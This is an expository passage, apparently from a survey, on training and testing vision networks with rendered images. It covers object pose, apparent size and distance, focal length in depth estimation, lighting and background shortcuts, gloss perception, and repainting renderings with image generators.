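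On new objects in the standard pose, the fine-tuned networks averaged 82.7 percent accuracy. Changing only the pose lowered accuracy by 50.0 points, to about 33 percent. Changing the background lowered it by 22.1 points, the size by 20.2, and the colour of the light by 3.2. CLIP lost 50.8 points when the pose changed, despite being pretrained on more than 400 million captioned images. When Ibrahim and colleagues fitted linear probes instead of fine-tuning, the networks were less accurate in the standard pose, at 72.3 percent, but lost less when the pose changed, 42.0 points. Fine-tuning on a single pose therefore improved accuracy in that pose but made the networks more dependent on it.

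Adding varied poses for all the objects narrowed the gap, but it remained large for pose even when half of the images varied. Ibrahim and colleagues then varied the pose in only 27 randomly chosen classes, and for only half of the objects in each. The pose gap was 60.3 points, compared with 50.0 when no class varied. Their table's caption describes these numbers as differences between the two groups of classes, but the text describes them as drops in accuracy, so the comparison with 50.0 may not be exact. On either reading, tolerance to pose changes did not spread to the remaining classes, except those very similar in meaning to a class that had varied.

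Varying pose in only some classes might do harm because pose then stops being a nuisance, as the previous section defined it. If only 27 of the 54 classes ever appear in unusual poses, pose is no longer independent of class. An unusual pose in the training set always means one of those 27 classes, which gives the network one bit of information about the answer. Training rewards the network for using that bit, so it then misclassifies tilted objects from the other 27 classes. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their numbers.

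Perin and Deny offer a more general reason for the lack of carry-over. They rotated handwritten digits to eight angles, 45 degrees apart, and left upright images of one digit, such as 5, out of training. Three types of network classified new digits well at the trained angles but did considerably worse on upright 5s. Training for more than 1,000 epochs didn't help, but using more closely spaced angles did.

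Perin and Deny's theory relies on the known mathematical result that training a network with extremely wide layers is equivalent to kernel regression. In kernel regression, the label for a new image comes from a weighted combination of the training labels, with weights that depend on how similar the images are. The architecture fixes the measure of similarity in advance, so the network never learns a general rule from the other digits, such as "rotation does not change the label". An upright 5 gets the right label only if the tilted 5s on either side of it are similar enough to outweigh images of other digits. This requires clearly different classes and closely spaced angles. Real networks have layers of finite width, and their effective measure of similarity changes during training. The theory leaves this out, but its predictions matched every experiment Perin and Deny ran on rotated digits.

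Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, found some carry-over of a restricted kind. They trained networks to tell apart 50 3D models, such as 50 airplanes, using 4,000 rendered images of each. Between 10 and 40 of the models appeared in every orientation. In one version of the experiment, the rest could spin fully around one axis but turn no more than about 6 degrees around a second and 14 degrees around the third. The networks then had to recognise these restricted models in orientations not shown during training.

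Accuracy in unseen orientations rose with the number of 3D models that had appeared from all sides, mainly for orientations that differed from a familiar one by a turn around the camera's line of sight. Such a turn rotates the picture without bringing any new part of the object into view. Cooper and colleagues scored each unseen orientation by how closely it resembled a familiar one turned in this way, how small a turn separated the two, and whether the object's silhouette matched. A formula based on these scores correlated with the networks' actual accuracy at above 0.8 in every condition.

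The tolerance spread between categories, from airplanes to the abstract figures that psychologists use in mental rotation tests. A fixed measure of similarity does not easily explain this, because some of these orientations were far from any in which the restricted 3D models had been shown. But the experiment used fixed lighting, and the networks gained little on rotations that bring a new side of the object into view. A network that has never seen the underside of a particular airplane has no evidence of what it looks like.

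Rendered training sets should vary the pose of every class, which takes almost no extra work because the program can rotate any model it can load. But more variation isn't always better for the final task. Task2Sim, a system that picks rendering settings to suit a downstream task, settled on a single pose.

### Training on several views of the same thing

In the experiments so far, each image is a separate training example, and a shared label is the network's only sign that two images show the same object from different sides. In *Beyond Flatland*, Gupta, O'Connell and Egger (2021) proposed making 3D variation the main content of pretraining. Earlier work had pretrained networks on 2D fractals, with one formula per class, and had matched ImageNet pretraining on most of the final tasks. Gupta and colleagues planned to replace the fractals with meshes that a program assembles at random from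 cubes, spheres, cones, cylinders and rings. Each mesh would be its own class, rendered from many viewpoints under many lights, and the dataset would have 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each.

The paper also proposes a control dataset, FlatWorldDB, which would use the same kind of 3D objects without any variation in pose or lighting. Comparing the two datasets would separate the effect of this variation from the effect of using meshes instead of fractals. But the paper describes planned work and contains no results, so it provides no evidence that 3D variation helps.

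Later networks learned from sets of images of the same scene taken from different places. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested one of them, VGGT, which is trained to predict the depth of each pixel and the position of each camera. Each trial of their test has two pictures of one object from different sides and one picture of a different object, and the task is to pick the odd one out. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0 and people scored 78.9, a difference that is not statistically significant. DINOv2, a large network trained on single images, scored 28.5. VGGT uses DINOv2 as its first stage, so most of the improvement must come from what VGGT adds.

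The comparison isn't entirely even. Bonnen and colleagues had VGGT process the two pictures together and scored it by its confidence that they matched, but had DINOv2 process each picture separately and scored it by the similarity of its activations. VGGT was also trained on natural-looking scenes, not on renderings of isolated objects as in *Beyond Flatland*. The result still shows that a network can become much better at relating two views of an unfamiliar shape, without any training on that test, when its training task depends on how the views fit together.

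### Unusual poses and current models

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested people and neural networks on rendered images of 51 kinds of object, shown without a background, either upright or randomly rotated (*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*). For each image, they had to choose between two names, so guessing would score 50 percent. People with unlimited time were right on 98.9 percent of the rotated objects. Five networks that process only images scored 99.6 percent on upright objects but 67.1 percent on rotated ones. The same networks scored between 91 and 100 percent on objects turned by only 10 degrees, so the rotation caused the errors, not the rendered look of the images.

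The test was harder than a random sample of poses would have been. Ollikka and colleagues chose 45 of the 96 rotated pictures because another network, Noisy Student EfficientNet, had misclassified them. On the other 51, the five networks averaged 80.0 percent. This helps explain why *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) called the largest networks of the time, including one that Ollikka and colleagues later tested, "quite robust". Among models that handle both images and text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5 percent on rotated objects, GPT-4o 84.8 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and Gemini's score shows that a neural network could already recognize objects in unusual poses about as well as people on this test.

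More recent tests require models to do more than name an object. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) scored networks on marking out objects seen from viewpoints increasingly far from a set of reference views. DINOv3, DINOv2, DINO and CLIP held up best, while SigLIP2 and especially TIPS got much worse at the most extreme viewpoints. DINOv3 was generally the strongest, but on coat racks and guitar stands it was among the worst at those viewpoints. *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (2026) tested how well models that combine images and text answer questions about orientation. They scored 30 percent lower on questions that involve rotating an object than on identifying the pose of a stationary one.

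Wang and colleagues' OR-Bench tests separately whether models can notice a rotation and whether they can measure it, using turntable views of 73 products, taken every 5 degrees. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the 12 models tested, could tell whether an object had turned between two pictures 97.9 percent of the time. It scored 53.1 percent when it had to say whether the turn was below 60 degrees, between 60 and 120, or above 120. Guessing gives 33.3 percent on that task, and people score 88.9. Stronger models released since then may score higher.

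When Wang and colleagues asked three open models to choose the exact angle from nine options, 92 to almost 100 percent of the answers were 0, 90 or 180 degrees. The models favoured the same three angles even without a picture, so the preference comes largely from the text of the question and what the models had learned about angles from text. People scored only 56.5 percent, but most of their mistakes were near misses, such as 30 degrees for 45.

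On the three-way question, a linear probe fitted to the last layer's activations beat the model's own answers by 17 to 19 points, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The models had therefore encoded some information about the size of the turn that they didn't use. On exact angles the probe had almost no advantage, so that information was probably missing from the activations or in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Wang and colleagues then trained a small decoder on other multi-view images to read the approximate rotation from each model's frozen activations, and gave the result to the model as text. This raised average accuracy over the eight OR-Bench tasks by 7.9 to 12.6 points, depending on the model.

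## Distance, object size and position in the frame

Turning an object brings new sides of it into view, while moving it nearer, farther or sideways mostly changes its size and position in the picture. Two formulas describe these changes and show what cannot be determined from a single picture.

### Image size and image position

The projection formula from the first section places a point at *u* = *fX*/*Z*, where *X* is the point's sideways offset, *Z* is its distance, *f* is the focal length in pixels, and *u* counts pixels from the centre of the image. Suppose a flat object of width *S* faces the camera, with its left edge at *X* and its right edge at *X* + *S*. Its width in the image is

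*s* = *f*(*X* + *S*)/*Z* − *fX*/*Z* = *fS*/*Z*

A camera with a focal length of 256 pixels and an image 256 pixels wide has a field of view of 53 degrees, within the 40 to 60 degrees that *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) gives for most cameras. In this image, an object 1 metre wide spans 128 pixels at 2 metres and 64 pixels at 4 metres. An object 2 metres wide at 4 metres also spans 128 pixels. Distance also changes position in the frame. An object half a metre to the right of the camera's line of sight appears 64 pixels from the centre at 2 metres and 32 pixels at 4 metres.

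For a given camera, an object's size in the image depends only on the ratio of its real size to its distance, so neither can be determined from the image alone. If every length in a scene doubled, including the distance to the camera, every point would stay at the same pixel. Estimating distance in metres requires other information, such as the fact that the object is a door and that doors are about 2 metres tall.

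The formula also applies to each part of an object. If a box is 1 metre wide and 1 metre deep and its front is 2 metres away, the front spans 128 pixels and the back 85. With the front at 4 metres, the two faces span 64 and 51 pixels, so the box looks flatter. Shrinking the first picture by half would give 64 and 43 pixels, so resizing a photograph only roughly imitates a change of distance. *Rethinking Annotation for Object Detection* (2024) lists perspective among the differences that remain after researchers resize objects to match the training images. Moving the object in a renderer changes both its size and its perspective correctly.

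### Equal object size in TDW-117

The longest axis of every object in TDW-117 has the same length, *L*, so *S* in the formula hardly varies. Xie and colleagues mention no change of lens, so *f* is presumably constant too. Distance is then *Z* = *fL*/*s*, and a network could estimate it from apparent size alone.

Image size is an inexact guide to distance because it also depends on shape and pose. A ball looks equally large from every side, but a broom of length *L* at distance *Z* spans *fL*/*Z* only when it lies across the line of sight. If the broom turns 60 degrees from that position, its image is about half as long, as if it were twice as far away. To correct for this, a network would have to take account of the object's shape and orientation.

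Xie and colleagues report no test in which object size varies, so their networks' reliance on apparent size is inferred from the published recipe rather than measured. The surroundings probably offer few other clues to distance. With random positions and poses, many objects must float in mid-air, so they lack the point of contact with the floor that helps indicate distance in photographs.

A simple test would be to multiply each object's size by a random factor between one half and two, render new images and feed them to the trained network. If the network relies entirely on apparent size, doubling an object's size will halve the estimated distance. If it relies on the surroundings, the estimate will stay the same. Results in between would show how much each clue contributes. Training a new network on objects of varied size would instead measure how accurately distance can be estimated from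 these images without the size clue. If the objects kept their real-world sizes, a network could still use apparent size, but it would first have to recognise a car as a car to know that it is about 4 metres long. When all objects are the same size, the network can estimate distance without recognising the object's category.

The labels for sideways and vertical position also depend on distance, because Xie and colleagues recorded the object's centre in the camera's three-dimensional coordinates. The target is therefore *X*, not the pixel position *u*, and rearranging the formula gives *X* = *uZ*/*f*. An object 64 pixels to the right of centre is half a metre to the right if it is 2 metres away, and a metre to the right if it is 4 metres away. A network that used only the pixel position would predict the same *X* for both objects. A 10 percent error in distance produces a 10 percent error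 in *X*.

Dividing one formula by the other gives *X*/*L* = *u*/*s*, so an object's sideways offset, measured in object lengths, is the same in the scene as in the image. If all the objects are the same size, a network could estimate sideways position by comparing two lengths in the image, without working out the distance separately. Objects of varied size would therefore probably disrupt position estimates as well as distance estimates.

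The distance label, *Z*, is measured along the direction the camera points. For an object 2 metres ahead and 1 metre to the side, *Z* is 2 metres, although the straight-line distance is 2.24 metres. The perspective formula also uses *Z*, but people usually mean the straight-line distance when they say "distance".

### Apparent size in training and testing

A network that names objects has to recognise them at different apparent sizes, even though it doesn't have to report their distance. A convolutional network has to learn this from its training images, because each filter covers a fixed number of pixels, so a wheel 30 pixels across and one 120 pixels across produce different activations.

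Touvron and colleagues found that the usual way of preparing ImageNet photographs made objects larger in training than in testing. During training, a program cuts a random rectangle out of each photograph and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. During testing, it resizes the whole photograph until the shorter side is 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224. If *σ* is the side of the training rectangle as a fraction of the photograph's side, then for a square photograph the same object's two apparent sizes are related by

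test size / training size = *σ* × 256/224

The program draws a value of *σ* between 0.28 and 1, so objects in test images are on average about 0.80 times as large as in training, and a third as large at the smallest.

As expected, enlarging the test images corrected the mismatch without extra training. A ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels classified 77.0 percent of test photographs correctly at 224 pixels, 78.4 percent at 288 and 76.6 percent at 448. The best of these sizes, 288, is close to the predicted 224/0.80 = 280.

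But larger test images also contain finer detail and change the typical activations in the last layers, so this experiment doesn't isolate apparent size. When Touvron and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layers at the new size, the best test size rose to 384 pixels and accuracy reached 79.0 percent. Stronger evidence comes from *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020), which trained one network at several resolutions at once. This raised accuracy at high resolutions and lowered it at the lowest. Both effects weakened when the researchers reduced the mismatch in apparent size, which suggests that the mismatch partly caused them.

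In tests by Ibrahim and colleagues, changing an object's size without changing the background lowered networks' accuracy by about 20 points, while moving the object within the frame lowered it by only 6.4. They suggest that shifting a photograph by some pixels, a routine step in training, closely imitates a change of position, but no simple edit of the whole picture changes an object's size relative to its background. Cropping, for example, enlarges both together. As with pose, the loss from changes of size was still large when half of the training images showed objects at unusual sizes.

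More pretraining data can make networks less sensitive to an object's size and position, though not in every case. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) tested networks on cut-out objects pasted onto plain backgrounds at chosen sizes, positions and angles. The test set, which *SI-Score* (2021) describes in more detail, has 611,608 images made from 614 objects and 867 backgrounds. As the pretraining set grew, the networks' answers depended less on size and position. Ibrahim and colleagues compared networks pretrained on 1.2 million and on 14 million photographs. With linear probes, the larger set reduced the loss from changing size from 25.3 to 14.9 points for a ResNet-50, but increased it from 25.1 to 26.7 for a vision transformer.

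The effect of size also depends on the object and the scene. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) rendered 3D models from 16 ImageNet classes at many scales and used them to test a ResNet-18 pretrained on photographs. Accuracy varied strongly with scale, more for some objects than for others. The network usually recognised an orange at twice the normal zoom, but failed at that zoom in one sunlit mountain scene. A test that changed only zoom, or only the background, would have missed this failure. All of these recognition results date from 2022 or earlier, and current models may handle changes in size much better.

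### When the focal length is unknown

In a rendered image, the experimenter sets the focal length. Photographs from the internet often lack this information, and without it, even knowing an object's true size is not enough to calculate its distance. An object 1 metre wide spans 128 pixels at 4 metres with a focal length of 512 pixels, and also at 2 metres with a focal length of 256 pixels. Similarly, *MetricHMSR* (2025) notes that a person who appears the same size in two cameras is twice as far from the one with twice the focal length.

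The two pictures are identical only if the object is flat. The front of the box described above spans 128 pixels in both, but the back spans 85 pixels with the short lens and 102 with the long one. Perspective therefore gives only a weak clue to the focal length. *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation* (2025) shows a reconstruction that still resembles the real scene in shape, even though it was made with twice the true focal length.

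The problem matters most for metric depth estimation, where a network predicts the distance in metres to the surface at every pixel of a single picture. According to the survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), many early methods assumed all pictures came from cameras with the same or similar focal lengths. *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 recent models and describes how each uses the focal length.

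Metric3D-v2 learns distances as if one camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels had taken every photograph. It then multiplies its output by *f*/1000, where *f* is the real focal length, so overestimating *f* by 20 percent makes every distance 20 percent too long. DepthVLM resizes each photograph until its focal length is 1,000 pixels, which works because resizing a picture changes its focal length in pixels by the same factor. UniDepthV2 and UniK3D feed the network the direction of the ray through each pixel, or predict these directions when the camera is unknown.

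MoGe-2 and one version of *MetricAnything* (2026) predict a 3D point for each pixel, then use perspective to estimate the focal length by searching for the value at which the points project back onto their own pixels. A separate network output sets the scale in metres and is not affected by the focal length.

Seven of the 11 models can run with or without the true focal length. Supplying it made all seven more accurate, as measured by the share of pixels whose predicted distance was within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. Averaged over seven sets of photographs, that share rose from 74.0 to 87.5 percent for MoGe-3 and from 85.7 to 87.5 percent for the *MetricAnything* model. Jiang and colleagues count a picture as a failure when fewer than half of its pixels meet this standard. MoGe-3 failed on 23.8 percent of pictures without the focal length and 7.7 percent with it, the lowest rate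 of any model. In 78.8 percent of the failures across all the tests, the models got the shape of the scene right and erred only in its overall scale.

When models are given the focal length, they still fail in ways that are consistent with the ambiguity between size and distance. In the HAMMER dataset, a robot arm filmed the same tables from the same positions with and without objects on them. The 11 models, all given the true focal length, failed on an average of 49 percent of the pictures of empty tables and 30 percent of the matching pictures with objects. Adding the objects reduced the error in scale for ten of the models. The objects' familiar sizes may not be the only reason, because objects also add texture and edges.

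Texture alone doesn't seem to help models judge distance. On recordings of boards covered in posters, which can be printed at any size, nearly all the models underestimated distance, typically by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. They made no such consistent error on recordings of plain boards, but those recordings had different camera movements, so the posters may not be the cause.

*FoundationGeo* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used rendering to test whether varied focal lengths in the training images help. The researchers rendered two sets of images of the same scenes along the same camera paths, one with a fixed focal length of 1,320 pixels and one with many focal lengths. They added one set or the other, only 23,700 images, to a training collection of about 10 million images, most of them photographs. The table gives the percentage of pixels in test photographs whose predicted distance was within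 a factor of 1.25 of the true distance, averaged over seven test sets and for two sets with focal lengths that were rare in the original training images.

| Rendered images added | Average | DDAD (driving) | DIODE (indoor and outdoor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 69.6 | 55.2 |
| One focal length | 78.9 | 71.7 | 63.9 |
| Many focal lengths | 80.8 | 74.7 | 69.7 |

The last two rows use matching scenes and camera paths, so the difference between them comes from the variation in focal length. The difference is small on average and larger on the two difficult sets. The size of the gain on DIODE is uncertain, since Jiang and colleagues measured 61.7 percent there for the released model. That may be because they prepared the images differently.

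Liu and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining error comes from focal lengths that are rare in training. Jiang and colleagues tested two models, DA3METRIC and UniK3D, on HAMMER pictures and gave them the true focal lengths. Both models still failed on 91 percent of the pictures that most other models failed on, compared with 9 and 27 percent of the rest. Wrong guesses about focal length can't explain those failures, although training on too narrow a range of focal lengths might still contribute.

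## Lighting, skyboxes and backgrounds

Pose, distance and focal length determine which pixels an object covers. Lighting determines the brightness and colour of those pixels, and the background fills the rest of the frame. In ThreeDWorld, one setting changes both the lighting and the background.

### A sun and a panorama

TDW has one main light source, which represents the sun. It lights surfaces directly and casts shadows. The skybox supplies ambient light from all directions, and most indoor scenes also have small lights where their lamps are.

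TDW's skyboxes are high-dynamic-range images. An ordinary digital photograph has a maximum brightness, so the sun and a white wall may both appear as pure white. A high-dynamic-range image records how much brighter the sun is, which lets the renderer use the skybox as a light source. A bright window in the skybox lights the object from that side, and a sunset tints the object orange.

As Gan and colleagues explain, TDW adjusts the sun to match each panorama. It sets the sun's height to suit the time of day in the photograph, which determines how long the shadows are. On flat ground, an object of height *h* casts a shadow of length *h*/tan *e* when the sun is at angle *e* above the horizon. A 1-metre post casts a 1.73-metre shadow at 30 degrees and a 0.58-metre shadow at 60. TDW also matches the sun's strength and direction to the darkness and direction of the shadows in the photograph. If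 a script rotates the panorama, the light, reflections and shadows change with it.

For a matte surface, which scatters light evenly, the brightness that reaches the camera is

brightness = (ρ/π) × [*V E* cos θ + ∫ *L*(ω) max(0, *n*·ω) dω]

where ρ is the share of light the surface reflects and *n* is the direction it faces. *V E* cos θ is the sun's contribution: *E* is its strength, θ is the angle between *n* and the sun, and *V* is 1 in sunlight and 0 in shadow. The integral adds up the ambient light from every direction ω, where the panorama has brightness *L*(ω). Light that strikes the surface head-on counts most. Game engines only approximate this integral. Where the camera sees the skybox itself, the pixel simply shows *L* in the direction of view.

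### One panorama changes two things

The same *L* supplies both the distant background and the ambient light. Replacing a beach at noon with a dim car park therefore changes the brightness, tint and shadows on the object as well as the pixels around it.

Changing the skybox changes both the lighting and the background, which makes their effects hard to separate in experiments. If a network trained on images with 100 skyboxes recognises more objects in photographs than one trained with a single skybox, the gain could come from the varied light or the varied backgrounds. Rotating the panoramas adds variety but doesn't separate the two, because the light turns with the view. Xie and colleagues chose a random skybox for each image in TDW-117, so their networks always trained with both kinds of variation. Nearby walls and ground are less of a problem because they come from the scene's own meshes,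 which the program can choose separately from the skybox.

To separate the effects of lighting and background, a researcher needs four training sets: one with both fixed, one that varies only the lighting, one that varies only the background, and one that varies both. Varying only the lighting or only the background requires lighting the object with one panorama and showing something else behind it.

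With a plain background, researchers can vary the lighting without changing what is behind the object. Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues (2026), in *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks*, rendered 36 shapes under each of 36 lighting environments, from three viewpoints each, and showed the objects to their networks against a uniform grey. The light came from realistic surroundings, but the networks saw them only as reflections on the object.

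Another option is to light the object with a lamp that the experimenter controls and paste the rendered object over a photograph, so that the lighting and background can vary independently. In tests by Ibrahim and colleagues, changing the background lowered accuracy far more than changing the colour of the light. Changing the light's direction might have a larger effect than changing its colour, because it moves the shadows.

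Pasting an object onto a background breaks the physical match between them. A chrome kettle pasted over a snowfield doesn't reflect the snow, casts no shadow on the ground, and may have highlights on the wrong side. Malizia, Enting and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Diffuse the Object, Keep Its Label* that pasting leaves out the light that bounces between an object and its surroundings. A network trained to find objects might learn to rely on these mismatches, which don't occur in photographs.

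Peng, Sun and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Deep Object Detectors from 3D Models*, tested how much surface texture and background matter in rendered training images. They collected 3D models for 20 object categories, 5 to 25 per category, and gave them either a uniform grey surface or textures taken from photographs. The background was a colour photograph, a greyscale photograph or plain white. They made about 2,000 training images for each of the six combinations, ran them through AlexNet, a network from 2012, and trained classifiers on its last hidden layer to find objects in photographs.

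For the version of AlexNet already trained on photographs of the same 20 categories, four of the six combinations gave similar scores, including grey objects on white. The other two, grey objects on photographic backgrounds, scored 6 to 9 points lower, possibly because a plain grey surface doesn't stand out from a photograph. The effect of the background therefore depended on the object's texture, which an experiment that varied only one of them would have missed.

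The other version of AlexNet, trained only on ImageNet, did best with realistic textures on photographic backgrounds, in colour or greyscale. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned all its layers on renderings with realistic textures and colour backgrounds, its mean average precision rose from 18.9 to 22 percent without any labelled photographs of the objects. This score is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. With greyscale backgrounds, the fine-tuned network did much worse.

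### The background shortcut

Peng and colleagues chose about 40 background photographs for each category, showing places where the object is likely to appear, such as blue sky for aeroplanes and a lake or ocean for boats. This makes the images more realistic, but it allows a background shortcut, in which a network gets the right answer by recognising the background instead of the object. A network that has only seen boats on water may call a duck on a lake a boat and fail to recognise a boat on a trailer.

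The mutual information defined earlier measures how much information the background carries about the object's category. If there are 20 equally common categories and each has its own backgrounds, the background carries log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, enough to identify the category from the background alone. If ten categories appear only indoors and the other ten only outdoors, it carries 1 bit. If the program chooses the background independently of the category, it carries none.

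The shortcut helps a detector less than a classifier, because a detector also trains on patches of background without an object and so learns that sky alone is not an aeroplane. Sky around a vaguely aeroplane-shaped patch can still help it, and aeroplanes usually appear against the sky in the photographs that Peng and colleagues used for testing. Some of the benefit of realistic backgrounds in their experiment may therefore come from a cue that would fail on an aeroplane in a hangar.

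Random placement prevents the shortcut in large image sets. TDW lets any model appear in any environment, so a script can place a sofa on a beach or in a living room. If TDW-117 used 100 skyboxes, each pairing of a category with a skybox would have about 110 images, and chance would typically shift that number by about 10. Differences that small would barely help a network predict the category. Chance imbalances would matter more in a set of a few thousand images, and a full grid such as PUG: Animals removes them entirely.

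Discarding images can bring back the shortcut of recognizing objects by their backgrounds. The program behind the first TDW image set rejects views in which scenery hides too much of the object. If wardrobes are rejected more often in a cluttered room than in an open field, the remaining images will show more wardrobes in fields, even though the program chose scenes at random. Gan and colleagues don't report whether this happened, but anyone with the saved labels could check by counting how often each category appears in each scene.

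A uniform background also prevents the shortcut, but it doesn't train the network to ignore clutter. A later section covers training without backgrounds and a 2026 audit that found a background shortcut.

Training on random backgrounds also teaches a network to ignore useful information about where objects usually appear. A network that has learned that cups are often on tables, for example, can make a better guess when a cup is small or blurred. Whether ignoring this information helps depends on whether objects will appear in their usual surroundings when the network is used.

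### Testing a trained network in 408 panoramas

A network trained on photographs can learn background shortcuts. Leclerc and colleagues used 3DB to look for them in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. 3DB renders a 3D model under many conditions, runs the images through an existing network and records where the network fails. Their 408 environments were high-dynamic-range panoramas that also lit the object, as in TDW.

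They began by rendering objects from 16 classes in 20 of these environments, at random positions, orientations and sizes. Average accuracy was five times lower on a grey pier than in a factory yard. The background mattered much more for an orange or a lemon than for a tennis ball.

Leclerc and colleagues then placed a coffee mug in all 408 environments. The network did best in environments tagged as skies, fields or mountains, and worst in those tagged as indoor, city or building. This is the opposite of what we would expect if it relied on typical surroundings, since people usually photograph mugs indoors. They attribute the result to clutter, because accuracy was lower in panoramas with more edges. In some environments the network predicted objects that weren't there. Its second most common prediction was "birdhouse" for the mug beside a pond and "traffic light" for the mug on a pavement.

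The clutter explanation is plausible, but lighting could also explain the result, because outdoor panoramas light the mug differently from indoor ones, with a bright sky above and often a strong sun. Testing the clutter explanation would require lighting the mug with one panorama and showing a different one behind it.

Leclerc and colleagues ran a more controlled test of context. ImageNet's photographs of mugs usually show coffee in them, so they rendered the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee, from viewpoints that showed the inside. The network was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. Its prediction was the same for every liquid at only 20.7 percent of viewpoints. The background and the object's shape did not change, so the liquid must have caused the differences.

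Surface texture had a larger effect. When the researchers replaced the textures of eight objects with animal skins, such as zebra or crocodile, the network lost 90 to 95 percent of its accuracy on images it had classified correctly. Its new answers matched the texture more often than the shape. The pitcher was an exception, and the network most often called it a vase. Vases in ImageNet have very varied surfaces, which may have forced the network to rely on their shape.

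These failures also occurred in photographs of real objects. Leclerc and colleagues built a 3D model of a real studio and, for each of several objects, selected five renderings that the network got right and five that it got wrong. They then arranged the real objects to match and photographed them. In 85 percent of cases, the network was either right on both the photograph and the rendering or wrong on both. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill. Metal is hard to render accurately because much of its appearance comes from reflections of its surroundings.

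ResNet-18 is small by today's standards, and current models may well be less easily misled. But the method works on any network, and it can show which change caused an error as long as the renderer changes only one thing at a time.

### Separating material from light

A bright patch on a surface could be white paint, a reflection of a window, or the side of a bump that faces the sun. To judge what a surface is made of, a network has to work out how much of the pattern comes from the light.

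*Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss* (Storrs, Anderson and Fleming, 2021) tested whether a network could learn about gloss without labels. Its 10,000 rendered images showed bumpy surfaces that filled the frame, leaving no background. Each surface was either glossy or nearly matte, had a random colour and random bumps, and was lit by one of six real-world lighting environments. Material and lighting varied independently.

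The researchers trained ten copies of a PixelVAE on these images. A PixelVAE compresses each image into a short code, here ten numbers, and learns to predict each pixel from the code and the preceding pixels. The PixelVAEs received no labels for gloss, lighting or shape. For comparison, the researchers used labels to train ten networks to classify surfaces as glossy or matte. Each of these networks also had a layer of ten activations.

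A linear classifier could tell glossy from matte surfaces with 99.3 percent accuracy using the PixelVAE's code and 99.4 percent using the labelled networks. The PixelVAE's code, learned without labels, was much better for identifying which of the six environments had lit the surface, by roughly 28 to 34 percentage points. The PixelVAE had separated material from light because both help to predict pixels and they change the image in different ways. The labelled networks were trained only to distinguish gloss and encoded less about the light.

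The arrangement of the codes fits the lighting formula. Images of glossy surfaces formed separate clusters for the different environments, while images of matte surfaces formed one large cluster. A matte surface averages the light from half of all directions, which blurs the details of the environment. A glossy surface reflects a small part of the environment at each point, so the details remain visible.

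Storrs and colleagues also had 20 people rate the gloss of 50 new surfaces. The PixelVAE codes explained 84 percent of the variance in their ratings, compared with 73 percent for the true reflectance and 40 percent for the networks trained on labels. People tend to see bumpier surfaces as glossier even when the material is the same, and the PixelVAE predicted the general pattern of such errors in 18 of 20 image sequences.

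The result does not depend on the six original environments. A PixelVAE trained on ten other surface shapes and 50 other lighting environments still separated the original glossy and matte surfaces with 91.4 percent accuracy. The networks could also roughly sort close-up photographs by gloss, but they failed on surfaces very different from their training images, such as fabrics with high-contrast patterns.

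Morimoto and colleagues used a harder task, with a continuous range of gloss and many more shapes and lights. They collected human judgements of 3,888 images. People largely agreed with one another, but their judgements correlated only moderately with the true reflectance (0.52). Networks trained to estimate the true reflectance from these images did not do well either. After training on about 380,000 additional images, a ResNet-18's estimates correlated with the truth at about 0.9, while those of a network with three convolutional layers stayed below 0.7. The additional images introduced new shapes and new lighting as well as more training data, so the experiment doesn't show how much the varied lighting contributed.

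Imitating people was much easier. A network with a single filter, trained on human judgements, correlated with those judgements at 0.65, more than any network trained on the true reflectance. Morimoto and colleagues conclude that people judge gloss with simple computations rather than by working out the physical reflectance. Storrs and colleagues instead proposed that people learn to separate the causes of an image. But both studies found that people make consistent errors that a physically correct estimate would not.

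The lighting in the training images also affected the filter, whose colours ran from yellowish to bluish, like the range of natural daylight. When Morimoto and colleagues shifted the colours of the lighting and trained a network on the new images, the filter's colours shifted accordingly.

### Repainting renderings with generative models

Realistic lighting and materials take a lot of manual work, so researchers increasingly use image generators to repaint simple renderings, as He and colleagues did for their viewpoint images.

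Pasios (2026), in *A Hybrid Approach for Closing the Sim2real Appearance Gap*, measured how much more photographic renderings look after repainting. One of the test sets was Virtual KITTI 2, which has 2,126 images of driving scenes rendered in Unity as copies of real recordings. Pasios compared them with the real recordings using CMMD, which measures the difference between two sets of images from their CLIP activations. The original renderings scored 3.73. Repainting them with FLUX.2, an image generator, reduced the score to 2.49, and using REGEN, a network trained to make game images resemble a particular set of photographs, reduced it to 2.73. Using FLUX.2 and then REGEN reduced it to 1.78.

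Repainting is only useful for training if the labels still match the images. In *FIRE3D*, Xia, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used FLUX.2 to repaint 79,672 rendered videos of rooms for a network that reconstructs scenes in 3D. In the 3,000 frames they checked, 97.0 percent of labelled outline pixels were within two pixels of an image edge, almost the same as the 97.6 percent in the original renderings.

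That check covers the objects' outlines but not the light. Pasios's prompt told FLUX.2 to keep every object's position and scale, but also asked for "cinematic lighting", so the sun may not stay at the angle the renderer recorded. Repainted images can therefore train a network to find objects, but they are unsuitable for experiments that must change only the light. R3D2, which Malizia and colleagues describe, inserts 3D vehicles into reconstructed driving scenes and adds matching light and shadows without repainting the scene. This addresses the mismatch that pasting creates.

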